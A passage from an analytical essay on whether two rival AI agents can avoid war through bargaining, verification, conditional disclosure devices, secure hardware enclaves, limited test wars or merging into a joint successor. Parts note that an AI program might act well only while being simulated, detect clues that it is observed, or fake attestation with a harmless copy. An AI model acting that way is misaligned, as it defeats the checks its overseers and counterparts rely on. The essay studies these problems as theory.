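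However, Fey and Ramsay point out that in the standard model of trade, a buyer and a seller who both know that they would gain from trading can always do so, because some fixed price suits every type of buyer and every type of seller. Two agents on the brink of war always know that they would gain from peace, but there may be no fixed division that suits every type of either agent. A strong A facing a weak B needs a large share, and so does a strong B facing a weak A.

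### If a third party can punish

Peace becomes possible again if the agents can't attack after a third party has announced the settlement. Fey and Ramsay's 2008 article describes a procedure for the case in which every pair of war payoffs is equally likely. Each agent reports its war payoff, and the third party gives it that amount. If the two reports add up to more than 100, at least one agent must have lied, and the third party subtracts 100 units from what each asked for, leaving both with less than nothing.

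An agent whose war payoff is 40 would get 40 by telling the truth. If it reported 60 instead, it would get 60 two-thirds of the time and lose 40 the rest of the time, for an average of about 27. Telling the truth is therefore the best strategy, nobody fights, and the third party keeps everything that war would have destroyed.

The same method doesn't work on the strong and ordinary AIs. When both claim to be strong, both may well be telling the truth, so the claims aren't evidence that either is lying. Even an arbitrator who could enforce any ruling couldn't bring the risk of war below one in four when fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, because a strong AI that expected less than 55 from the ruling would attack instead of taking part. Enforcement therefore removes the risk of war in some cases but not in others.

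### Who would agree to a peaceful procedure?

Even when an always peaceful procedure exists, the two sides may want different ones. Fey and Ramsay show that the third party in the last example could give everything saved by avoiding war to either side without making war more likely, and they conclude that a mediator who can punish doesn't have to be impartial to keep the peace. But each side would presumably want the mediator that favours it, so the original dispute would return as a dispute over the mediator. For example, at even odds, if war costs each side at least 10 units, every fixed division that gives A between 40 and 60 is always peaceful. A would like the arbitrator to give it 60, and B would like A to get 40.

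One side might even prefer a procedure that risks war. In the earlier demand model, a procedure that never leads to war can give A at most 60, because a lukewarm B could pretend to be keen. The risky demand gives A 65 on average, so if A controls the rules, it has no reason to choose peaceful ones.

Letting the agents negotiate about the rules first doesn't avoid the impossibility results. Fey and Ramsay suggest treating the choice of a procedure as part of a larger game, to which the revelation principle also applies. If no procedure is always peaceful, then no procedure for choosing procedures is either, at least once the agents know their types.

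The AIs in the hidden-strength example might have more success if they could choose a procedure before either knew whether it would be strong. With a cost of war of 10 units each, the best voluntary procedure would give each of them 47.5 on average, while an unconditional even split would give each 50, so both would choose the split. Fey and Ramsay asked in 2007 whether states could ever agree to a peaceful institution in this way, and left the question open. But an AI that later turned out to be strong would expect 55 from attacking, so the agreement would last only if neither AI could back out.

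## Can an agent prove its strength without losing its advantage?

The proofs that no procedure can guarantee peace in some disputes leave out verification, which means checking a claim against evidence the claimant could not easily fake. For example, an ordinary AI that claims to be strong would fail a test that only a strong AI could pass.

### When proof is free

In the simplest case, an agent can prove its strength without using up resources or giving away anything else. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that such an agent may end up revealing everything, even if it would rather keep quiet. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, she should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the worst. The salesman then does best to disclose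 everything.

Economists call this unravelling, and the same thing happens in a dispute over 100 units. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Only A knows which, but it can prove it to B. The two sides divide the stakes according to the odds as B sees them. If A never proved anything, B would put A's chance of winning at 50 per cent and give it 50 units. The strongest type can get 75 by proving its strength, so it does. B then knows that a silent A is one of the two weaker types and offers it only 37.5. The middle type can get 50 with proof, so it provides proof too. B can then infer that a silent A is the weakest type, which gets 25.

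Unravelling depends on several conditions. If it always worked, step 2 of the LessWrong argument, in which an agent with a hidden advantage has a reason to reveal it, would hold without any special promises. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) reviews some of the ways unravelling fails.

B has to know that A can prove its strength. Suppose that half the time A has no means of proof, and B can't tell when. B then can't distinguish the weakest type from stronger agents that lack proof, so B's best estimate of a silent A's chance of winning rises to about 44 per cent. If each side loses 10 units by going to war, a strong A without proof expects 65 from fighting. It won't accept 44, so war follows in one case out of six.

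Proof must also use up fewer resources than war would, since a strong A would otherwise rather fight. And A has to gain something from being believed. If B makes a single offer that A can only accept or refuse, B will use the proof to offer A exactly its war payoff. Even the strongest type then gets no more than it would by fighting, and weaker types do better if B stays unsure. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies relationships like this one, where one side would use full information to push the other down to the least it would accept. In some equilibria, an agent that has evidence to show does worse than it would without any.

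Finally, the known guarantee of full unravelling doesn't cover cases where types of agent want to be mistaken for one another in a cycle. The salesman always wants his product to look better, so no cycle arises. But a strong agent that expects to fight may want to look ordinary while an ordinary one wants to look strong.

### When proof destroys the advantage

A's advantage may be a method that works only while B doesn't know about it, such as a way to exploit a flaw in B's defences. Suppose 100 units are at stake and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. With the method, A would win 80 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff from war is 70. If A demonstrates the method, B repairs the flaw and the odds become even. A's expected payoff from war falls to 40, and B has no reason to concede more than 60.

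A therefore stays silent. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A has such a method, B expects 34 units from war and would concede at most 66. A wants at least 70, so it attacks, although both sides would do better if A took 80 without a war.

The LessWrong exchange offers a remedy for this. The two agents first agree on a check and on what would count as passing it. B then commits to giving A 80 units if A passes and 50 if it fails. A demonstrates the method only after B has committed. B should accept these terms because they leave it with 20 units instead of 10 if A has the method, and no worse off if A doesn't.

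| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks while the method is secret | 70 | 10 |
| A demonstrates the method, B repairs the flaw, and they fight | 40 | 40 |
| A demonstrates the method and B keeps its promise | 80 | 20 |

The table also shows why an ordinary promise from B isn't enough. Once B has seen the method, it expects 40 from a war and only 20 from the deal, so it would break its word if it could. The exchange suggests that B could build a successor AI that visibly contains the promise, while A watches. If A can rely on this, it loses nothing by demonstrating the method. The unravelling argument then applies again, so if A still refuses the check, it probably has no advantage to demonstrate.

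### The theorem on conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) turn this idea into a theorem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their model, two or more agents face a dispute. Each knows its own type, and they share a common prior about everyone's types. An agent can prove its exact type or stay silent, but it can't prove a false one.

Before the dispute begins, all the agents simultaneously submit devices, which are sets of instructions that nobody can override afterwards. One part of each device determines which other agents will learn the agent's type, and the other part determines what the agent will do in the dispute. Both parts can depend on the other agents' devices, and the agents can also use a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss.

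The instructions depend on the other agents' devices rather than their decisions, because depending on decisions could be circular. If A will disclose only once B has disclosed, and B only once A has, neither ever will. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking whether the other agents' devices match the agreed one. If they all match, an agent discloses its type and plays its part in an agreed outcome. If one agent has submitted a different device, the others disclose nothing to it and punish it.

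The theorem and its converse establish that the agents can sustain an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that the agents could bring it about if they knew each other's types. It must also give every type at least as much as that type could get while being punished by agents whose types it doesn't know. For agent $j$ of type $t_j$, this means

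$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_j(t, a_j, \tau_{-j}) \mid t_j\,\right],$$

where $x_j(t_j)$ is what the agent expects from the agreed outcome, $u_j$ is its payoff, $t$ is the list of everyone's types, $a_j$ is its best reply to the punishment, and $\tau_{-j}$ is the punishment itself.

In the proof, if everyone submits the agreed device, they all learn each other's types and so have the information they need to carry out the agreement. An agent that submits a different device is punished and learns nothing about the others' types, and by the second condition it can't gain from this. Disclosure has to be conditional because the punishment might fail if that agent knew the others' types.

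Incentive compatibility, which caused most of the difficulty in bargaining without verification, is no longer necessary. An ordinary agent would still prefer a strong agent's terms, but the agreed device gives it only the terms set for its proven type. When war is the punishment, dividing the stakes according to the true odds always meets both conditions, because each type's average share exceeds its war payoff by its cost of war. In the hidden-strength example, these devices could eliminate the risk of war, which otherwise couldn't fall below one in four.

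### An army with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example is a country, A, whose army has a weak point. The army is either strong or ordinary, and the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. A rival, B, could launch a sneak attack on one of them. B would gain if it guessed right but lose more if it guessed wrong, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors who came to judge the army's strength would also find the weak point.

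Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 10, and A has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and a 50 per cent chance if it is ordinary. As long as B thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60 per cent, B's best single offer is 40. A strong A refuses that offer and gets 70 from war. If it let the inspectors in, B would raise the offer to 70 but would also attack the weak point. If the attack reduced A's payoff by 15, A would end up with 55, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

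With a conditional device, A admits the inspectors only if B's device gives A 80 units and rules out an attack on the weak point. B gets 20 units, and each side gets 10 more than it would from war.

In their 2022 version, DiGiovanni and Clifton add that A wouldn't need such a device if it could show its strength while hiding its weak point, because a strong A would then prefer to disclose. By their own figures, though, a strong A would be indifferent, since B's offer would equal A's war payoff. Their more important point is that a neural network may have no clean boundary between the part that shows how strong it is and the part that shows how to attack it. An AI that had to share its whole network to prove one thing would have the same problem as the country with the weak point.

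The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but agents might not find it. In this example, both sides prefer peace to war if a strong A gets anything between 70 and 90. If A submits a device that would give A 85 and B submits one that would give A 75, the devices don't match and the agents punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention this difficulty and call their framework an idealised standard that no current AI system or human institution meets.

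### Programs that simulate each other

Two agents that agree on the outcome may still have written their devices differently, and devices that look for an exact match would then register the difference as cheating. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton replace the devices with computer programs that simulate each other. Each program discloses its agent's type and keeps to the agreement if it finds that the other would do the same.

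Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, because each simulation contains another. The solution, which they adapt from work by Caspar Oesterheld, is for each program to cooperate unconditionally with some small probability $\varepsilon$. This eventually stops the chain, but it also gives a cheat a small opening. If no agent can ever get more than $u$, a cheat gains at most

$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right).$$

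With stakes of 100 units and $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 units. But the chain of simulations is certain to stop only when two successive levels both draw the unconditional option, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 10 per cent reduces this to 110 levels but lets a cheat gain up to 23 units, more than the war would destroy. Since the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels, real agents would need a faster method.

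### Letting copies do the inspecting

Letting others inspect an agent's source code could expose its secrets, a problem also raised in the LessWrong exchange. One of DiGiovanni and Clifton's two suggestions is for agents to keep their strategy and their private information in separate modules and show only the strategy.

Their other suggestion is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full but can't do anything outside the box. They work out what the two devices require and report only that to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents. The box only provides security, so the agents don't need a mediator to make decisions for them. With the secret method, B's copy would watch the method work and report that A should get 80. B itself would learn that A was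 strong, but not how to repair the flaw.

This also makes the deal easier to keep, because it relies less on B's commitment than before. B still doesn't know about the flaw, so it expects only 10 from war and would rather keep the 20 it gets from the deal.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study this use of ignorance more generally. They imagine that an agent can take a pill, in view of other agents, that makes it forget chosen facts. The agent remembers taking the pill but can't recover what it has forgotten. In one example, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. If the shop remembers whether the customer bought on the first day, it charges a buyer more on the second. Customers anticipate this, so some who would otherwise buy on the first day don't, and the shop earns an average of 45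 over the two days. If it commits to forgetting, it charges 50 on both days and earns an average of 50.

Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to war. Each country would send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals would negotiate on the basis of what they had seen and then forget it, so neither country could use it in a surprise attack. They argue this informally and don't prove a theorem about war. B's general would also have to remember the conclusion that A is strong, while forgetting the details of the weapons. Otherwise B would go back to thinking that A was probably ordinary and would regret having agreed to give it 80.

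### Can hardware keep the secret?

Unlike a human general, a computer can delete what it has learned. The usual proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what program is running.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such hardware to solve a problem inventors face. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it, so the inventor reveals nothing. Under the proposal, both sides would send AI agents into a trusted execution environment to negotiate. The program would release the idea and the payment together if the agents agreed, and delete everything if they didn't.

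They prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents follow their principals' interests, the inventor will disclose the whole idea. Each side gets half the gain from working together. For example, if the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it, the investor pays 70 (the 40 plus half the gain of 60). The 40 corresponds to A's war payoff, because it is what the inventor can get from the secret without a deal.

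The arrangement can still be worthwhile if the agents make moderate mistakes. A spending limit caps how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. This is less reassuring for two rivals on the brink of war, because mistakenly rejecting a good offer could start a war rather than just lose a sale.

Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret the hardware could protect. They imagine splitting the secret among five providers, any three of which could collude to reconstruct it. The providers would be tempted to do this if the secret were worth more to them than the penalty they risked. Stephenson and colleagues assume a 4.4 per cent chance of detection and a loss of $7.5 billion for each provider, which puts the limit at about $1 billion, though they describe their assumptions as somewhat ad hoc. A method that could decide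 a war between two powerful AI systems might be worth far more, and the threat of losing customers might not deter an agent that expected to win the war.

The hardware has other weaknesses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely available system, explains that users must still trust the manufacturer to have built in no back door, to keep its keys safe and to have written firmware without exploitable flaws. Attackers with special equipment and physical access to the machine can also break the protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks of this kind that became public in 2025, and notes that they are harder to carry out in a well-guarded data centre. But if A owns the data centre, A also controls the guards. The rivals would then need a host they both trusted, even though the secure box was meant to remove the need for a trusted third party.

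### Could the proof be a fake?

A could put a harmless version of itself in the box and leave a different one in charge of its weapons. Attestation doesn't rule this out, because it shows what code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct or that it controls anything outside the machine. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that an agent may struggle to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. They also recognise that a program might behave well only while another program is simulating it. Their own programs are therefore never told how many levels of simulation they are running in, but a capable AI might find other clues.

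Faking is less of a problem when A is trying to prove that it is strong. If A's method breaks into a faithful replica of B's defences, an ordinary agent could not have faked that result. The main weakness of this test is the replica, because B wants A to fail and so has a reason to supply a version with better defences than its own.

Promises are harder to verify than strength, because no test can show what an agent will do once it can safely break its word. Greater capability may not help, because it would make agents better at both detecting and producing fakes, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

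### Does asking for a check reveal too much?

Stephenson and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate how merely mentioning a secret advantage can help a rival. Announcing that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival atomic bomb programmes avoid dead ends, even without any explanation of the method. They raise this as a problem for zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing anything else. If A uses such a proof to show that it can break into B's systems, B still learns that there is a way in.

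Suppose that B, once alerted, could reduce A's chance of winning from 80 to 65 per cent without finding the flaw. A's war payoff would fall from 70 to 55. If the two sides then failed to agree on a check, A would have done better to attack without saying anything.

The theorem on conditional disclosure avoids this problem because every type submits the same device, so submitting it reveals nothing. In practice, A would always offer to be checked, whether or not it had a secret. An ordinary A could do this too, since it would still get 50 if it failed the check. If A passed, B would still learn that A was strong. That does little harm if the deal settles everything, but if the two sides expect further disputes, B will start looking for the flaw.

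A commenter in the LessWrong exchange raised a harder case, in which the secret is a way to cheat on commitments. B could then give A 80 units and still face an attack. Demonstrating the method would prove that A's promises were worthless. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem excludes this case by assuming that nobody can override a device. An honest A would also struggle to prove that it had no such method, because it is much easier to show by testing that an agent has an ability than that it lacks one.

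### Agents that don't trust the box

Another objection in the exchange was that agents too distrustful to bargain may also be too distrustful to exchange information. In the theorem, agents don't need to trust each other, because an agent that submits the wrong device learns nothing, but they still need to trust the devices, which may be just as hard.

Current AI systems provide some evidence on this. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to act for an inventor answering an investor's questions. The prompt stated whether the conversation was taking place in a trusted execution environment. In some runs the model could also call a tool that checked the attestation. Another model scored how much of the invention the answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The averages over 2,000 runs were as follows:

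| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is supposed to be secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of security alone made the models more open, and a successful check added almost nothing on average. Seven models disclosed more after a successful check, but three disclosed less, and two of those cut their disclosure by about 71 per cent. A failed check made all ten more guarded. Bottazzi and Park had earlier given language models a secure channel in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more.

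Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognise danger but can't reliably recognise safety. But the experiment may be a little unfair to the models, because it didn't use a real trusted execution environment and the attestation was only a line of text that anyone could have written. A model that stayed guarded after reading it was arguably right.

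## When do checking and bargaining cost more than fighting?

Even a reliable check isn't worth making if it uses up more than the war it would prevent. Suppose that reaching a deal, checking the claims behind it and keeping it cost A and B a joint amount $K$, measured as a share of the stakes. They then have only $1-K$ to divide. A wants at least its war payoff, $p-c_A$, and B wants at least $1-p-c_B$, so a deal can beat war for both only if

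$$(p-c_A) + (1-p-c_B) < 1-K, \quad\text{or}\quad K < c_A + c_B.$$

A deal saves the two sides something only if it costs less than their combined costs of war. If war would cost each side 20 out of 100 units and a deal would cost 30 in total, avoiding war saves them only 10 between them.

Who bears $K$ matters only if the two sides have to spend it before they know the terms. If they agree on terms first, the division can compensate whoever bears it. Suppose the odds are even, each side spends 15 on talks and checks, and B then makes a final offer. B can offer 30, which is what A would now expect from war. After subtracting what it spent, A has 15 left, but it would have expected 30 if it had attacked at the start. If A can foresee this, it won't begin the talks.

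When a war would destroy little, checking and bargaining must use up even less to be worthwhile. If one AI could disable the other within seconds and each would lose only 1 unit by fighting, reaching a deal would have to use up less than 2 units. The limit can also be tight when a war would be destructive but one-sided, because the weaker side can't concede more than everything in dispute. In the earlier case of the secret weapon, the two sides would lose 40 units between them by fighting. But A expected 75 from fighting, so a deal that used up more than 25 of the 100 units would leave too little to satisfy A unless B added something from outside the dispute.

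### Checking every claim or only some

In the hidden-strength example, where fighting destroys 10 units for each AI, the best procedure without checks makes two strong AIs fight. This happens in a quarter of encounters and destroys 20 units each time, so the average loss is 5 units per encounter. Checking each other's strength in every encounter would prevent these wars but use up $K$ units each time, so it is worthwhile only if $K$ is below 5.

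The AIs can do much better by checking only when both claim to be strong:

| Claims | What the AIs do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | Split evenly without a check | 50 each |
| One strong, one ordinary | Split unequally without a check | 70 for the strong one, 30 for the other |
| Both strong, and both claims are true | Check, then split the rest evenly | $50 - K/2$ each |
| Both strong, but one claim is false | Check, then penalise the bluffer | 10 for the bluffer, $90-K$ for the other |

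Two strong AIs would each get 40 from war, so the check is worth making whenever $K$ is below 20. This limit is four times the limit for checking everyone.

A weak AI still gains nothing by bluffing. An exposed bluffer will accept 10, because it could expect no more from fighting a strong AI. A false claim of strength therefore yields 40 on average, the same as honesty, just as it did when two claims of strength led to war. The strong rival has no reason to fight the bluffer either, since it gets $90-K$ by settling, which is more than the 70 it would expect from war.

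As before, the AIs have to commit in advance, here to the check, since two strong AIs would rather skip it, split the stakes evenly and save $K$. But a check is much easier to commit to than a war.

The scheme also works only if war is fairly destructive. If each side lost only 5 by fighting, a strong AI would demand 75 from an ordinary one, and a bluffer that failed the check would get 15. Bluffing would then yield 45 on average and honesty only 37.5, so the AIs would have to check some claims of strength even when the rival admitted to being ordinary. When war is less destructive, avoiding it saves less and can require more checking.

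Economists call this kind of problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why many contracts ignore relevant information. A bond, for example, pays a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt, however well the firm's project does. In his model, only the firm knows what it has earned, and investors must use up resources on an audit to find out. The contract fixes in advance when an audit will take place. If there is no audit, the firm must pay a fixed amount, because otherwise it would report whichever earnings let it pay least.

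Under fairly general conditions, the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when the firm's earnings are low. A firm with high earnings makes the fixed payment, while a firm with low earnings is audited and pays less. Firms gain by pretending to be poor and AIs gain by pretending to be strong, so in both cases the contract should require checks on the claims that bring better terms.

Townsend also found that random audits can be better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of an audit may be enough to keep people honest. The AIs' procedure already works partly like this, since an AI that claims to be strong doesn't know whether its rival's report will trigger a check. With the terms in the table, they can't safely skip any more checks. An arbitrator who could impose terms could skip more. If $K$ were 10, it could give a strong AI about 63 against an ordinary one and check only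 two-thirds of the cases in which both claimed to be strong. But a strong AI that could still attack would reject 63 once it knew that its rival was ordinary.

In Townsend's model, audits could be extremely rare if penalties could be harsh enough. Two AIs on the brink of war can't rely on such penalties, because a bluffer would fight rather than accept a penalty that left it worse off than war. Townsend also assumes that audits never make mistakes. A check that misses some bluffers deters them no better than an accurate check that the AIs sometimes skip, but it uses resources every time.

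### Inspections that help the inspector

Inspectors' salaries are probably a small part of $K$. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the budget for monitoring is typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They accept that a high enough budget could ruin a deal, but suspect that this is rare. Yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons, and in 2016 they spent $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output, on their militaries. Coe and Vaynman find the lack of agreements as puzzling as war, because states could negotiate the same balance of power and save most of the money.

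Inspections can reveal whether a state is cheating on a deal, but they can also reveal where it is vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal therefore needs enough openness to deter the inspected side from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. If inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating immediately, so a deal would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to explain why states fail to reach a deal.

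A simpler calculation shows how this affects the condition on $K$. Suppose that inspecting B raises A's chance of winning by $\Delta$. A will then attack unless it gets at least $p + \Delta - c_A$. B could have refused the inspection and fought for $1-p-c_B$, so it won't accept less than that. Both can be satisfied only if

$$K + \Delta \le c_A + c_B.$$

An inspection that raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is therefore as big an obstacle as one that uses up 10 per cent of the stakes. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 units, war costs each side 10, and a free inspection would raise A's chance from 50 to 75 per cent. A would then demand 65 after the inspection, leaving B with 35, but B could expect 40 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting. If each side inspects the other and the information helps whoever attacks first, the shift in the chance of winning, $\Delta$, counts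 twice.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam himself, so inspectors couldn't examine one activity without learning about the other. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusal as evidence that it had something to hide. Unravelling depends on this sceptical inference, which was wrong here because inspections threatened Iraq's government even if it had no weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors established the truth at modest cost.

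It is hard to know whether the two governments would have made a deal if inspections had been safe for Saddam, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But Coe and Vaynman cite recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, so that danger was at least part of their reasoning.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, which took years to build. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would expose how few supplies it had. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons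 of comparable impact, because software is small and looks much like its civilian equivalents. Two AIs whose weapons were mostly software would probably also find it hard to limit them without inspections.

Better inspection methods can reduce how much each side reveals. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors should be able to visit any missile-related site at any time, but later decided it couldn't accept this itself. In the second round of talks, it suggested inspecting only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without revealing technical details of the others. In 1987, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The new method was only part of the reason for the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also come to think that inspections would embarrass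 its military more than weaken it.

The arms races in these examples account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to minor disputes, though it doesn't mean that the danger of inspections caused that much spending. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold if both sides can arm.

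### Slow talks, armed peace and neutral arbiters

Delay can ruin a deal in the same way as a revealing inspection. Suppose that two sides are competing for a prize worth 100 units, each would lose 10 units by fighting, the odds are even, and B's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points for every week of talks. After four weeks, B expects 60 from war, so A can't get more than 40 from a deal, which is what it could have expected from attacking at the start. Any longer talks are worse for A than an immediate attack would have been, even if the talks use no resources. B has a reason to prolong them, unless it first hands over something to compensate A for its declining position.

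Keeping the peace may also take resources. If both AIs keep their weapons after a deal, they have to go on guarding against each other, whereas a decisive war would remove one of them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may attack partly to avoid spending on a continuing arms race. Suppose that guarding against each other uses up 1 unit of the two AIs' combined resources each year. If they discount the future by 5 per cent a year, this is equivalent to losing 20 units today, but at 2 per cent it is equivalent to losing 50. If war would destroy 40 units, the more patient AIs would rather fight. Patience can therefore favour war when peace requires permanent spending, even though it made peace easier when the agents only had to wait for a better offer.

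This argument is weaker if the winner would still need its weapons against somebody else. The two AIs could also save money by disarming together, but that brings back the problem of inspections. They can therefore spend more on checking each other or more on defending themselves, and $K$ includes what they spend on both.

One objection in the LessWrong exchange is that, to prevent cheating, the two agents might have to put all the relevant resources under a neutral arbiter's control before they start bargaining. That would make $K$ much larger. The objection seems too strong, because a deposit can deter cheating if it is worth more than B or any other cheater would gain. In the earlier example of the secret method, B would gain 20 units by breaking its promise after seeing how the method worked, so the arbiter would only need to hold slightly more than 20 of B's 100 units.

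However, the arbiter has to be able to stop B from taking the deposit back by force, and few third parties might be strong enough to resist a powerful AI. The arbiter also has to be trustworthy. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspector could in principle satisfy both sides by reporting only whether a state had complied. But a state may fear that the inspector is biased or that its enemy has infiltrated the inspector's staff, as Iraq had reason to believe.

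### Testing strength with a smaller fight

When full inspections are too demanding, agents might be able to estimate their odds of winning in an easier way. The fallback proposal in the LessWrong exchange was for the agents to fight a simulated war, or a real one over 1 per cent of the resources, after committing to accept the result.

A simulation could use very few resources, but the agents would be unwise to let a single run decide who gets everything, because the loser would accept defeat only if it had no way to back out, as with a coin toss. The agents could instead run the simulation 100 times and divide the stakes according to how often each side won. Each would then get a share roughly equal to its chance of winning, which is more than it would expect to get from war. If the stakes were worth 100 units and each side lost 10 units by fighting, an agent would have reason to fight only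 if it thought its real chance of winning was at least 10 percentage points higher than its share.

Both agents would accept such a division if they trusted the simulation, but its accuracy depends on the forces they report. An ordinary AI that reported having a strong AI's weapons would get a strong AI's share. The agents therefore still have to check the inputs, perhaps in the kind of secure box described earlier, so a simulation removes much less of $K$ than it first appears to.

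A real war over 1 per cent of the resources doesn't have this problem, because an ordinary AI can't fight like a strong one. If losses shrink in proportion, the small war would destroy only 0.2 units instead of 20. But one small war reveals little about A's strength. Suppose B is ordinary and thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning each war, or ordinary, with a 50 per cent chance. If A wins once, B should raise its probability that A is strong from 50 to about 62 per cent. If A wins five in a row, B should raise it to about 91 per cent, and the five wars together would destroy only 1 unit.

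This would be well worth doing if the odds in the small war were the same as in the large one, but they might not be. If A has a secret method that works only once, it won't use it in a war over 1 per cent of the resources. A's chances would then look worse in the small wars than they really are, and A would reject a settlement based on those results. Some weapons may also have no small version. Agents would accept the result as binding only if neither was saving a major advantage for the large war and both were confident that the loser couldn't expand the fight.

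Limited fighting can also test an opponent's strength, even if the two sides haven't agreed beforehand to use it that way. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two sides that take turns making offers and fight a battle after each rejection. One side doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. It can learn from the opponent's offers, which may be misleading, and from battle results, which the opponent can't fake but which depend partly on luck.

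If both sides are patient enough, they fight at most two battles. The uninformed side begins with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. A moderately strong opponent fights one battle and then makes an acceptable offer. A very strong opponent fights the first battle, makes an offer it knows the other side will reject, fights again, and accepts the next proposal. Slantchev concludes that a war can end once both sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if neither is sure who would eventually win. Neither side has to commit to accepting the result of a battle, because each settles when further fighting is no longer worthwhile.

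In this model, an agent's willingness to keep fighting can reveal more than the battles themselves. Uncertainty helps weak agents because they get better offers than they would if the other side knew their strength. It hurts strong agents because they have to fight to prove theirs. Powell studied a similar process in which only the uninformed side makes offers and gradually raises them. When that side doesn't know its opponent's strength but the opponent is probably weak, the two may fight at least one battle before they settle.

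It isn't clear that the damage from such a test would stay small. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, observe that buyers and sellers in standard models reach agreement quickly if they can make frequent offers, but find that when the private information is about military capability, wars can last a long time under reasonable assumptions. If the test destroys nearly as much as the war it was meant to replace, the agents gain very little from it.

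The prospect of worse terms can also prolong the fighting. Accepting a modest offer may reveal that an agent is weak, and the other side may then want to replace the offer with a worse one. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* considers bargainers who can't commit to keeping their offers, as part of an explanation for long conflicts with little serious negotiation. A weak agent in this position may prefer to keep fighting, which makes it harder to distinguish from a strong one. Spaniel and Bils also found that fighting is a poor way to learn how much an agent wants to conquer its rival.

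Even a perfect test of strength would not guarantee peace. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) shows that two fully informed sides can fight a costly war in equilibrium, although a peaceful equilibrium also exists. Fully informed agents would still have to coordinate on the peaceful one.

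## Could the two agents merge instead of fighting?

Even fully informed agents may fight if neither can rely on the other to keep a deal. The LessWrong exchange suggests a radical way around this. The two agents could merge, which means replacing themselves with one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. One participant imagined it in four steps:

1. The agents bargain over the design of a joint successor.
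2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually hand over all their resources to it.
4. Both shut down, and the successor carries on with their combined goals.

The combination would be a weighted sum. An agent's utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The successor would choose whatever gives the highest value of

$$w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B,$$

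where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two utility functions and $w$, a number between 0 and 1, is A's weight. The successor would have no reason to break the deal, because carrying it out is all that it wants.

### Would merging be cheap for AIs?

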